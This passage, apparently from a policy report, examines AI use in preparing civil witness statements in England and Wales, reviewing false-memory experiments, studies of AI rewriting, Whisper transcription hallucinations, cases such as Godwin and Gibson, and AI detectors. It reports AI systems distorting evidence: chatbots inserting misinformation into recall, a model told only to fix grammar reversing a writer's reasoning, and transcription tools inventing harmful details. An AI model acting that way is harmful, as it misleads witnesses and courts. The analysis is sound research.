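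*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment with subtler misinformation. After reading an article, the 180 participants either read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollections than the misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and that the article had no personal relevance to the participants. People may be harder to mislead about an accident that injured them.

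A chatbot that only asks questions and records the answers can improve recall. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 British adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a short account to ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asked set questions and did not comment on the answers. Another third gave one to a human interviewer, and the rest gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth. The ChatCharlie group recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 52 for the human-interviewer group and 38 for the group that gave no early account. Accuracy was about 89%, 90% and 85% respectively. The paper's text also reports fewer invented details after an early account, but its table of averages does not support this.

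The benefit seems to have come from recalling the event early, since the human interviewer helped about as much. Even so, the study is evidence against treating every chatbot as a danger to memory. ChatCharlie's interviews were close to the kind that solicitors should conduct under PD 57AC.

*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the writing of a witness statement, though it is also one of the smallest. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second security video of a break-in and robbery. Fifteen minutes later, they wrote a statement with help from GPT. Some used the ordinary version, and others used one the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour after that, all the participants answered questions about the video.

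In the group with the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the robbery matched their actual recall more closely. In the other group, people who thought they remembered it clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. That group also judged the intruder more harshly, although everyone had watched the same video. Some of them asked GPT for details they might have missed, but a chatbot that did not see the event can only ask a question in return or guess.

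Every participant used GPT, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have written more accurate statements without it. It does suggest that the instructions given to a chatbot matter.

### Rewriting a hesitant account

The following example is invented, and no AI system produced either version. A shopper tells a solicitor about an accident in a supermarket:

> "I was near the freezers, I think. There was water or something on the floor. I'd seen the cleaner with the mop, but that might have been after. Then the lady was on the ground. I didn't actually see her go."

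A version "improved" for clarity might read:

> "I was standing near the freezers when I noticed that the cleaner had left water on the floor. A woman then slipped on it and fell."

The second version is shorter and easier to follow, but it changes the evidence in several ways:

- The doubts have gone. "I think" and "might have been after" no longer appear, and "water or something" is now "water".
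- The events have a fixed order, with the cleaner there before the fall.
- The cleaner is now the cause of the wet floor, and the wet floor is the cause of the fall. The shopper said neither.
- The shopper now seems to have watched the woman slip.

If the woman sued the supermarket, the order and the cause could decide the case. The shopper might still approve the new version because the place, people and puddle are the same.

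*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of how AI affects the certainty that readers see in a text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for each person from a numerical rating, bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The participants edited the AI's version until they felt it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without being told that AI was involved.

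On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Someone who had sounded near the bottom of the range for confidence gained 18.3 points, while someone near the top gained only 2.6. If the same happens with witness statements, AI will add the most certainty to hesitant accounts like the shopper's.

Ratings also shifted more when the AI had less material to work from. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.2 points when it worked from bullet points, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve" and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite". A solicitor may therefore take a greater risk by giving a chatbot rough notes than by giving it a complete draft, although a complete draft also carries risk.

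The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. When they preferred it, just over half said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

In a further study, Röttger and colleagues warned some of a new group of 669 writers about the distortions, but the warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. With another 769 writers, they told the models to preserve the writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce the extremity. Using specially trained software to choose among several AI drafts cut that distortion by about half, but writers liked the results less.

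The declaration that the Civil Justice Council recommended in October relies on witnesses to judge whether AI influenced the substance of their evidence. People in these studies readily accepted text that altered how they came across, so a witness could sign the declaration sincerely and be wrong. However, nobody in the experiments faced cross-examination or a warning about contempt of court, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people may check more carefully when more is at stake.

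The change in tone also affected how readers treated the writers. In a game with real money, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average, and the difference was largest where the AI had changed the impression most. A judge has much more information than these readers did, including the witness's answers in court, so the effect at a trial may be smaller.

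*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines meaning rather than impressions. The researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then measured how far each revision had moved from its draft, using software that represents a text's meaning as a set of numbers.

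The AI revisions changed the text more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to fix only the grammar. When asked for minimal edits, the models still cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students' revisions changed the share of any type of word by less than about 5%. Fewer pronouns can mean fewer phrases such as "I saw" and "he told me", which show a judge where the witness's knowledge came from.

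One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Under the grammar instruction, Claude-haiku removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's reason. The Council's interim report counted grammar correction among the administrative uses of AI, but this edit would be serious in a witness statement.

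The expert's comments may have prompted some of the changes, since they dealt with content as well as style. But the comments are unlikely to explain all the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models worked without them. The measured distances probably also reflect style to some extent, so the individual examples are better evidence of altered meaning.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to gpt-4o-mini. Those who used it heavily were 69% more likely than the group without AI to take a neutral position. They also felt the essay was less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with it. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without it. However, participants with access chose how much to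 use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

AI made the British writers seem more extreme and the Americans who used it heavily seem more neutral. One explanation is that the British writers had already stated an opinion for the AI to express, while many of the Americans left more of the thinking to the chatbot. Either change would matter for a witness, and the Council's February wording covered both by naming "strengthening" and "diluting" the evidence.

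Interviews suggest how people stop checking an AI's suggestions. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) spoke to people who had written with an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed and favoured one side of the argument. One participant read the suggestions in full up to about the fourth sentence, then "started believing in it" and accepted later ones without reading them to the end. A participant who disagreed with the assistant still accepted a few suggestions, intending to delete them later.

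Writing with AI may also change what people think. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which an AI writing assistant influenced both what participants wrote and the attitudes they later reported, though it didn't test their memories of an event. The robbery experiments make it plausible that a witness could remember a rewritten version, but they tested the effect of misleading questions and feedback, not of rereading a polished draft before trial.

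### Errors in transcription

The Council's working group was content to leave transcription unrestricted. Transcription software usually gets the words right but sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. Researchers have studied this most closely in Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still the default choice for transcription. In tests on 58 languages, it made about 7.5 errors per 100 characters in the typical language.

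Transcription software can invent text as well as mishear words. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found content with no basis in the audio in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. Around 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, or roughly four transcriptions in every thousand. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses. This is a particular concern with witnesses, who often pause when they are unsure, because an invented phrase could replace a pause that showed doubt.

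The rates are much higher when there is no speech at all:

- Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played Whisper sounds without speech. Its large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.
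- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of between 25% and 36% for four other speech models on recordings of noise, and 4.5% for a model designed to avoid the problem.

The gap between 40% and 87% for one model shows how much the result depends on the test sounds. None of these figures predicts how often an interview transcript will contain invented text, because an interview is mostly speech. Much of what Whisper invented was easy to recognise, such as applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles. But repeated acknowledgements were also common, and a stray "yes" after a solicitor's question could look like the witness's agreement.

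Social workers' records provide evidence from real use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published a study of AI transcription in social work in February 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, social workers were enthusiastic about the tools and many reported saving time, but the Institute warned that nobody was fully assessing or mitigating the risks of bias and invented text. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Parker, a member of the Institute's staff, argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care.

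The Institute's research also found that AI tools had invented harmful details in real cases. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports that one AI-generated summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. This error was in a summary rather than a word-for-word transcript, but when one product produces both, a solicitor who believes they are only transcribing an interview may be relying on text that the software has condensed. CARE also mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. These are individual cases and don't establish an error rate.

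Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, explained that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the audio is poor or silent, which makes the text more plausible but fabrication more likely. Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days by default. A parent who denies saying something then has no recording to prove it, and someone who did say it can falsely blame the software. Lefley noted that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription.

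Solicitors could do the same. A recording lets anyone compare the transcript with what the witness said, so transcription errors are much easier to correct than a false detail that has entered the witness's memory. The Council's decision to leave transcription unrestricted is therefore reasonable if the solicitor keeps the audio and checks the transcript against it, but harder to justify if the software has deleted the recording.

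### AI compared with human help

The rule committee has to compare AI with the people who already help witnesses, but few experiments do this. Some of the best evidence comes from interviews with children. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions. For 40 of them, ChatGPT wrote the questions and a researcher presented them. Untrained human interviewers questioned the others. ChatGPT's questions produced less false information overall because there were fewer of them, but the amount per question was no different.

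A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, compared AI with trained interviewers in two experiments. In the first, children gave more accurate answers after AI had composed the opening conversation that puts a child at ease. In the second, AI composed the questions about the event itself. According to HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing*, AI used fewer of the recommended open-ended questions than the trained interviewers, and its questions led to more errors about central parts of the event. AI therefore did at least as well as untrained people at asking about an event but had clear weaknesses compared with trained interviewers. Neither study involved solicitors.

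In the writing experiments, Röttger and colleagues compared AI's text with the writer's own paragraph, and Abdulhai and colleagues compared it with the students' own revisions. Neither tested what happens when a professional redrafts someone else's account. A solicitor might also have deleted the shopper's "I think", and in *Gestmin* Mr Justice Leggatt was worried about redrafting by lawyers. The experiments support the claim that AI can change an account without its author objecting, but they don't show that AI does this more than a solicitor would.

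The models are also getting old. Röttger and colleagues chose leading models of June 2025, and the robbery study used the even older GPT-4 to question witnesses. A newer model might be better at correcting only the grammar when instructed to. But Röttger and colleagues expect the distortions to continue, because all three of their models showed much the same pattern and developers train models to write text that people like.

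The participants also differed from most people who give evidence in a civil case. They watched strangers on video or wrote about politics, whereas a civil witness often describes their own life, months or years later, and may stand to gain from one version of events. Milne and May regard the effects on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities as unknown, and consider the question urgent.

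A more useful experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could film a staged accident, record bystanders' accounts of it, and have solicitors and current AI models turn the same recordings into witness statements. They could then count the doubts removed and details added in each draft, check both against the film, and see which changes the bystanders noticed before signing.

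## Which uses of AI the declaration would cover

In one experiment on rewriting, a model told to correct only the grammar of an essay reversed the writer's reason for a conclusion. This complicates the rule committee's task of separating harmless help with a witness statement from help that changes the evidence. A list of permitted tasks would not fully separate the two, because almost any such list would include grammar correction.

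### Administrative and substantive uses

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council proposed that the declaration should not cover administrative uses of AI, such as correcting grammar and transcribing speech. It was concerned with AI that generates "substantive content", but it did not define that phrase. It said only that administrative uses do not otherwise generate such content, so the meaning of each category depends on the other.

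The distinction works well at the extremes. Correcting "recieved" to "received" is administrative, while generating an account of a meeting from a one-line prompt is not. Between these, software can change the substance of a text while doing an administrative task. If a tenant writes "he said he'd sort it" and a grammar tool changes this to "he agreed to repair it", the statement now records a specific promise to make repairs, which the tenant did not write.

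Law firms differ on which uses of AI the February proposal would cover. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) advised against using AI to generate, edit or rephrase any part of a witness statement, while Reed Smith told its clients that grammar checking would be exempt. A checker that only underlines mistakes is consistent with both readings, but one that rewrites sentences is not. The Council acknowledged that the distinctions "are not the same in different contexts".

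The existing practice directions suggest a fuller meaning for "substantive", in which the substance of evidence includes how sure witnesses are and how they know. PD 32 requires witnesses to give the source of anything they do not know themselves, and PD 57AC requires trial statements to say how well the witness remembers important disputed points. A tool that deletes "I think" or "Dave told me" therefore removes information the rules require, even if the date, the place and the people stay the same. This reading is an inference from those rules, not the Council's own definition.

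### Does "artificial intelligence" need a definition?

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council had in mind systems said to perform tasks that require "intelligence", such as reasoning or learning, and generative AI in particular. It acknowledged "significant debate" about the technical scope of the term "AI", but thought the term might be clear enough for a court rule and asked consultees whether they agreed.

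The Bar Council doubted that "AI" has any workable definition, although it was commenting on skeleton arguments. The Law Society and CMS were more concerned about the words describing how AI is used. The Law Society wanted guidance on what it means to produce a statement with AI, and CMS expected close scrutiny of the phrase "generating content" unless it came with very clear guidance.

Emilie Jones, a litigation specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*, described uses of AI ranging from spell-checking, through research, summarising and rephrasing, to generating content. Because courts may punish inaccurate declarations, she thought people must be able to understand exactly what they are declaring and should not have to sign something "too wide, generic, or inflexible".

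The final report made the definition of AI less important because, according to Legal Futures, the recommended declaration depends on the result of using AI rather than on the tool. A witness does not have to decide whether a spelling checker is AI, because correcting the spelling does not change the substance. Neither Legal Futures nor Carolino mentions a definition of AI among the recommendations.

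A definition of AI would still matter whenever software changes the substance of a statement. Solicitors have long used templates, and one for road accident claims might insert "The weather was dry and visibility was good" unless somebody deletes it. The witness could truthfully declare that no AI influenced the statement if a conventional template program inserted that sentence, but not if an AI drafting tool did, even though the sentence would be equally unreliable.

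### How far "influenced" reaches

In the October test, "generated" is easier to apply than "influenced". AI generated the substance of a statement if it wrote a fact that appears in it. "Influenced" has no obvious limit, and lawyers told Law360 that it might cover even routine preparation and research.

In a large commercial case, disclosure software might pick a few hundred relevant emails out of two million. A solicitor shows one of them to a witness, who remembers a forgotten meeting that would otherwise not have been in the statement. Legal research can have a similar effect. A solicitor who learns from an AI research tool that a landlord's liability depends on notice of the defect will ask the tenant about notice, and the statement will include a paragraph on it. On the widest reading of "influenced", neither witness could sign the declaration.

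The Council can hardly have meant this. English courts have accepted disclosure software for a decade, and both witnesses are giving real memories in their own words, which the working group said it wanted to protect. The reported wording also allows a narrower reading. According to Legal Futures, the declaration concerns a statement prepared through the use of an AI tool that generated or influenced its substance, and Local Government Lawyer also refers to AI used in preparing the statement. So AI that affected the substance is covered only if someone also used it to prepare the statement. A judge could treat the email search as part of disclosure and the research as part of the lawyer's own understanding of the law.

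That argument is less convincing when the solicitor runs the search the day before the interview, specifically to find documents for the witness. A narrower meaning of "influenced" would be safer. The rule committee could say that AI influences the substance if it supplies, removes or changes something the witness says. The email search would then not count as influence, whenever it took place, because the software only found the email that reminded the witness.

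### Eight uses under the two wordings

The table applies both wordings to eight common uses. Three of the February answers are supported by the Council's interim report, which exempted spell-checking and transcription and named rephrasing as a use the lawyer would have to deny. The other answers are inferences from the wording, and a judge might reach different ones. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how widely a court reads the words or on what the AI did to the account.

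| Use of AI | February wording | October wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Not caught | Not caught | Correct spelling leaves the evidence as it was |
| Grammar correction that rephrases sentences | Caught | Unclear | February covered any rephrasing. Under the October test, the meaning or the degree of certainty would have to change |
| Automatic transcription of the interview | Not caught | Not caught | The words are the witness's, unless the software invents a phrase that stays in the statement |
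| A summary of the interview transcript that becomes the draft | Caught | Caught | AI writes the sentences and chooses what to leave out |
| An AI-made chronology shown to the witness | Not caught | Unclear | AI writes none of the statement, but the witness may adopt its dates or its order of events |
| Interview questions drafted by AI | Not caught | Unclear | The witness supplies the answers, but a leading question may supply a detail |
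| A witness asking a chatbot about the events beforehand | Not caught | Unclear | The witness may adopt a detail from the chatbot, and a court may or may not treat the conversation as preparation |
| Machine translation | Unclear | Not caught | AI writes every English word, but February dealt with translation separately. An accurate translation keeps the substance |

The February wording sets strict limits on using AI to write the text but covers almost nothing that happened before drafting. A solicitor could still have signed the declaration if the witness had spent an evening discussing the accident with a chatbot. The October wording allows more use of AI in the prose and can cover such a conversation. Given the evidence that suggestive questions from a chatbot can change what people remember, the October wording addresses the more serious risk, but it is much harder to apply.

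A criminal case shows how much a statement can differ from the transcript it is based on. In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it for a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime has affected the victim. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), the officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", focused on the knife offence, that would meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline and make a judge weep. The offender relied on this when he sought permission to appeal against his 44-month sentence.

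The statement in *Gibson* drew on what the victim had said, so the case illustrates how AI can influence evidence without inventing any of it, by choosing the most damaging parts and putting them first. Few civil solicitors would ask for that, but one who asks for "a clear two-page statement on the defect and when the landlord knew about it" is also telling the software what the evidence should achieve. By contrast, neither wording seems to cover a solicitor who uses an AI summary only to find their way around a two-hour transcript and then drafts from the transcript itself.

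It is harder to say whether the declaration would cover a chronology prepared by AI. If AI only puts ten dated letters in order, it adds nothing to what the letters show. But if it also dates an undated telephone call, and the witness then "remembers" that date, AI has supplied part of the evidence. The Business and Property Courts require a trial statement to list the documents the witness looked at, so the other side could at least ask about the chronology, but other courts do not require such a list.

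An AI declaration adds little for interview questions, because it makes little difference whether a solicitor or a chatbot wrote them. "What happened next?" is harmless and "When did he promise to repair it?" is leading in either case. PD 57AC already discourages leading questions on important disputed matters, whatever their origin, and a solicitor can strike them out before the interview.

A witness who consults a chatbot may face a conflict between two rules. Outside PD 57AC, a statement can include information from other sources if the witness identifies them. Suppose a witness to a road accident asks a chatbot what the weather was like that evening and writes, "I do not remember the weather, but ChatGPT told me it was raining." The source is poor, but the witness has identified it. However, the witness could not then declare that AI had not influenced the substance of the statement.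 The rule committee could avoid this by letting witnesses either deny AI's influence or disclose it.

New South Wales deals with some of these cases by exempting work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a witness's evidence. A similar exemption in England and Wales would probably apply to the chronology and the interview questions. Lawyers would find the rule easier to follow, but it would exempt some of the uses that can affect a witness's memory.

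### AI inside ordinary software

The judge in *Godwin v Godwin* saw no good reason for the two witnesses to use ChatGPT on their statements. He said they must have been able to use the spelling and grammar checker in Word. This assumes that Word is the safe choice, but Microsoft also sells Copilot as part of Word, and it can rewrite a paragraph within the document. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may not know whether it came from the spelling and grammar checker or from Copilot.

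Law firms have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The interim report noted that a firm's transcription tool may be built into the practice management software it uses to run its cases. A single product could transcribe an interview, summarise it and fill in a draft, while the solicitor sees only the draft. HMCTS, which runs the courts and tribunals, also uses business versions of products such as Copilot in its own secure systems.

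Some firms sell AI drafting as their service. CMS reports that Garfield Law, which is built around an AI platform, won its first trial in May 2026, in a claim for a freelancer's unpaid fees. A barrister argued the case in court, but the platform did the background work, including preparing witness statements. Garfield takes only small claims, worth up to £10,000, where the requirements for witness statements are much looser. If the new declaration applied to these claims, a witness whose statement the platform had drafted would struggle to sign the declaration. The rule committee therefore has to decide whether to include small claims, and if it does, it may be ruling on a business model that the solicitors' regulator has approved.

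In a report from Michigan Courts (2024), a co-chair of the working group on generative AI was sceptical of disclosure requirements because many legal tools already had it built in and because such rules would be hard to enforce.

The October test handles built-in AI better than the February one, but witnesses still have to ask about software. Reed Smith concluded from *Godwin* that a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from substantive influence afterwards. Witnesses have a similar problem before they sign. They may notice that "it might have been after" has become "it was before", but they cannot tell from the page whether the solicitor or the solicitor's software made the change. This no longer matters if they correct the sentence, but if they overlook the change, the truth of the declaration depends on whether the software made it.

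### Naming the tool

In February, the Council also considered dealing with hidden AI by requiring lawyers to name, in all the proposed declarations, the software they used. This would let readers verify that "a recognised and trusted AI model" had done the work, although the Council did not say who would decide which models to trust. It suggested that guidance might be enough.

The final report rejected a general duty on lawyers to identify the AI tools they use. Local Government Lawyer's account of the decision gave no separate reason for it, but included the group's conclusion that lawyers should remain responsible for their documents under their existing professional duties. The most likely explanation is the Council's worry in February that a named tool would appear to take over the lawyer's responsibility. A barrister who cites an invented case is at fault whether it came from an expensive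 legal product or a free chatbot, but a reader might treat the two differently if the document named the tool.

Readers can learn very little from an AI tool's name about the result of using it, which is what the working group decided to focus on. "Microsoft Copilot" would be an equally accurate label for the statement in *Gibson* and for a letter in which Copilot had corrected one heading. Suppliers also change the models behind their products, so the same name may refer to quite different software a year later.

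The argument for naming the tool is stronger when the document is evidence. In *Godwin*, one of the judge's reasons for caution was that the witnesses did not satisfactorily explain why they had called ChatGPT a "digital assistant". PD 32 already requires witnesses to describe how their statement was prepared, and the reported decision, which concerns lawyers, would not stop them from naming a tool when they do so. A sentence such as "I used ChatGPT to correct the spelling in my draft, and I have kept the draft" would be more useful to a judge than the name alone, because the other side could ask to see the draft and compare it with the statement.

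## Whether a false declaration could be detected and punished

If a witness says they used ChatGPT and keeps their first draft, the judge has something to check. The two witnesses in *Godwin v Godwin* mentioned using it but produced no drafts, so the judge had to decide how to treat a denial that nobody could test.

### The reasoning in *Godwin v Godwin*

In *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin*, Judge Klein (2026) heard a dispute between two brothers over the funeral of their father, Michael, who had died in November 2025. William wanted a cremation, while Jason wanted a burial in France, which their father had asked for in a home-made will in 2003. The hearing took two days in April 2026, and neither brother had a lawyer.

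A district judge had already ordered that the witness statements comply with PD 57AC and carry the signed confirmation it requires. Her order warned that the court might exclude a non-compliant statement or give it less weight.

Jason and his former wife, Lucie, were the witnesses who had used ChatGPT, which they called a "digital assistant". Each claimed that ChatGPT had kept every word of their own first draft.

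Klein considered why the witnesses had used ChatGPT when both seemed to him sophisticated and the district judge's order had explained in detail how to structure a statement. Jason could not satisfactorily explain the phrase "digital assistant". ChatGPT might have supplied it, or Jason might have chosen it to obscure his use of AI. Klein also did not have the first drafts. He concluded that he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words and had to approach them cautiously.

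Klein did not find that either witness had lied or that ChatGPT had changed their evidence, and he did not exclude the statements. He gave the use of ChatGPT as his reason for caution about Lucie. He was already cautious about Jason, who had made unfounded claims to his frail father in a recorded telephone call, and the use of ChatGPT only reinforced that caution. Klein was also cautious about William, for reasons unrelated to AI. It is therefore hard to say how much the use of ChatGPT counted against Jason.

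Another witness fared worse, although nobody suggested that AI had been used in her statement. Klein gave no weight to the statement of Natalie Jones, who supported William. It had neither a complete statement of truth nor the required certificate, but he treated her absence from the hearing as more significant.

The first step in the reasoning about ChatGPT is the weakest. People use chatbots out of habit, so the lack of a good reason for using one is weak evidence of what it did to the text. The missing drafts matter much more, because Klein could have used them to check in minutes whether ChatGPT had left every word in place.

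A letter in the same case shows how useful such a comparison can be. The father had signed the letter, addressed to a French court, in October 2025. William said that he had typed it at his father's dictation, suggesting perhaps three changes of phrasing. But Klein had a transcript of the father talking in hospital six days earlier, when he was confused and struggled to express himself. The letter was complex, and its language resembled William's own. Klein was sure that William had composed it alone. The transcript allowed him to make a firm finding about a human ghostwriter, whereas he could only suspect the use of ChatGPT.

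### Which sanctions would reach a false declaration

An AI declaration inside a witness statement would probably fall within the contempt warning that every witness already signs, because it would be a statement of fact. If the rule committee puts the declaration in a separate form, it should say expressly that the statement of truth covers the declaration.

Contempt is difficult to prove, however. A party needs the court's permission to bring proceedings over a false statement of this kind, and must then prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. The witness must also have known that the declaration was false or had no honest belief in it. In the writing experiments, people readily accepted AI text that changed how they came across. A witness who accepts such text but honestly believes the declaration has made an untrue declaration without committing contempt.

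PD 57AC gives judges more flexible powers over a trial statement that breaks its requirements, none of which requires proof of dishonesty. The table compares these powers with contempt and the option that Klein chose. The last column is an inference from the existing rules, because the committee has not yet written the new rule.

| Sanction | What the judge must find | Would it reach a false AI declaration? |
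|---|---|---|
| Contempt of court | A false statement made without an honest belief in it, beyond reasonable doubt | Only if the witness did not honestly believe it |
| Refusing or striking out all or part of the statement | A breach of PD 57AC | Yes, including an honest mistake, if the use of AI broke the practice direction |
| Ordering a new draft | A breach of PD 57AC | Yes, though a new draft cannot restore a memory that has changed |
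| Ordering the party to pay costs | A breach of PD 57AC | Yes, though the party may not have known what the witness did at home |
| Making the witness give evidence in chief orally | A breach of PD 57AC | Yes, and the judge would hear the account without the disputed text |
| Giving the evidence less weight | Enough doubt about whose account it is | Yes, without any finding that the declaration was false |

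Outside the Business and Property Courts, PD 32 lets a judge refuse a witness statement whose form breaks the rules, and disallow the cost of preparing it. Any civil judge can also give a statement less weight. The Council wanted the practice direction to give guidance on the existing penalties, as Legal Futures reported, and did not ask for new ones.

Oral evidence in chief is the best remedy. If the judge suspects that a chatbot wrote "the landlord agreed to repair the boiler", the tenant can put the statement aside and answer an open question about what the landlord said. This takes court time and will not help if the tenant now sincerely but wrongly remembers an agreement, but it avoids excluding evidence that may be true.

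Giving evidence less weight is the easiest sanction to impose, because the judge only has to doubt the declaration. A truthful witness can therefore be penalised too. If ChatGPT really did change nothing in Lucie's draft, she lost some credibility because she could not prove that.

### How far detectors can help

A suspicious opponent might run a witness statement through an AI detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. The best detectors are good at distinguishing wholly human writing from wholly AI-generated writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and one, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human.

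But few witnesses are likely to sign a text written entirely by AI. They are more likely to write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human writing that AI had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged text that AI had barely changed, and they struggled to tell slight polishing from heavy rewriting. A court would need to make that distinction, because the October declaration allows changes that don't alter the substance.

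Detectors may also be more likely to mistake human writing for AI output when the writer is using a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. These were early detectors, and the figure should not be applied to current products. The errors arose because the detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and a witness describing an accident in a second language may write that way. Before relying on a newer detector, a court would want to know how it performs on statements by such witnesses.

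Even a perfect AI detector could not establish whether a declaration was true. It could flag a statement because ChatGPT had corrected the punctuation, even though the witness could truthfully sign the declaration. It could also pass a statement by a witness who had discussed the accident with a chatbot, picked up a false detail and then typed the account unaided. A detector also cannot show whether the witness or the solicitor used the software, which may determine who is responsible.

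### What a positive result would mean

The value of a detector's flag also depends on what share of statements AI has shaped. Suppose, for illustration, a court receives 1,000 witness statements, and a detector catches 90% of those AI has shaped but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

If AI shaped 5% of the statements, there are 50 to find. The detector catches 45 and misses five. It also flags 5% of the other 950, which is about 48. So a flagged statement is slightly more likely to be innocent than not. If AI shaped 20% of them, the same detector does much better:

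| Share of statements that AI shaped | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 5 | about 48 | 49% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% |

In a civil case, a party normally has to prove that a disputed fact is more likely than not to be true (the balance of probabilities). A flag with no other evidence would narrowly fail that test in the first row and pass it in the second, although 40 people would be falsely accused. Both figures are far below the standard for contempt.

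If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, the first row would have about ten wrong flags, and about 83% of flags would be right. But if the detector wrongly flagged 20% of honest statements by people writing in a second language, and AI had shaped 5% of that group's statements, fewer than one flag in five would be right.

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth for the civil courts. In *R v FGD*, the criminal case about AI coaching, the Court of Appeal thought what had happened was "unlikely to be an isolated example", as Simmons & Simmons noted, but that remark doesn't give a rate. A flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse someone of signing a false declaration, though a judge could still use it alongside other evidence, such as a phrase that the witness cannot explain.

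A barrister writing in Doughty Street's *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* increasingly doubts that software or human judgment can reliably identify AI in a legal document, or show how much there is, without an admission, a clear audit trail or some obvious sign. The recent cases support this view. In *Godwin* the witnesses admitted using an AI tool, in *FGD* the complainant's phone held the documents, and a Canadian case depended on an obvious sign.

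### The Canadian declarations that hardly anyone made

The Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration about AI since 20 December 2023. The updated notice (Federal Court, 2024) requires any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content to say so in its first paragraph. The declaration can cover the whole document or identify particular paragraphs. According to the notice, the declaration's only purpose is to inform the court and the parties "so that they can govern themselves accordingly".

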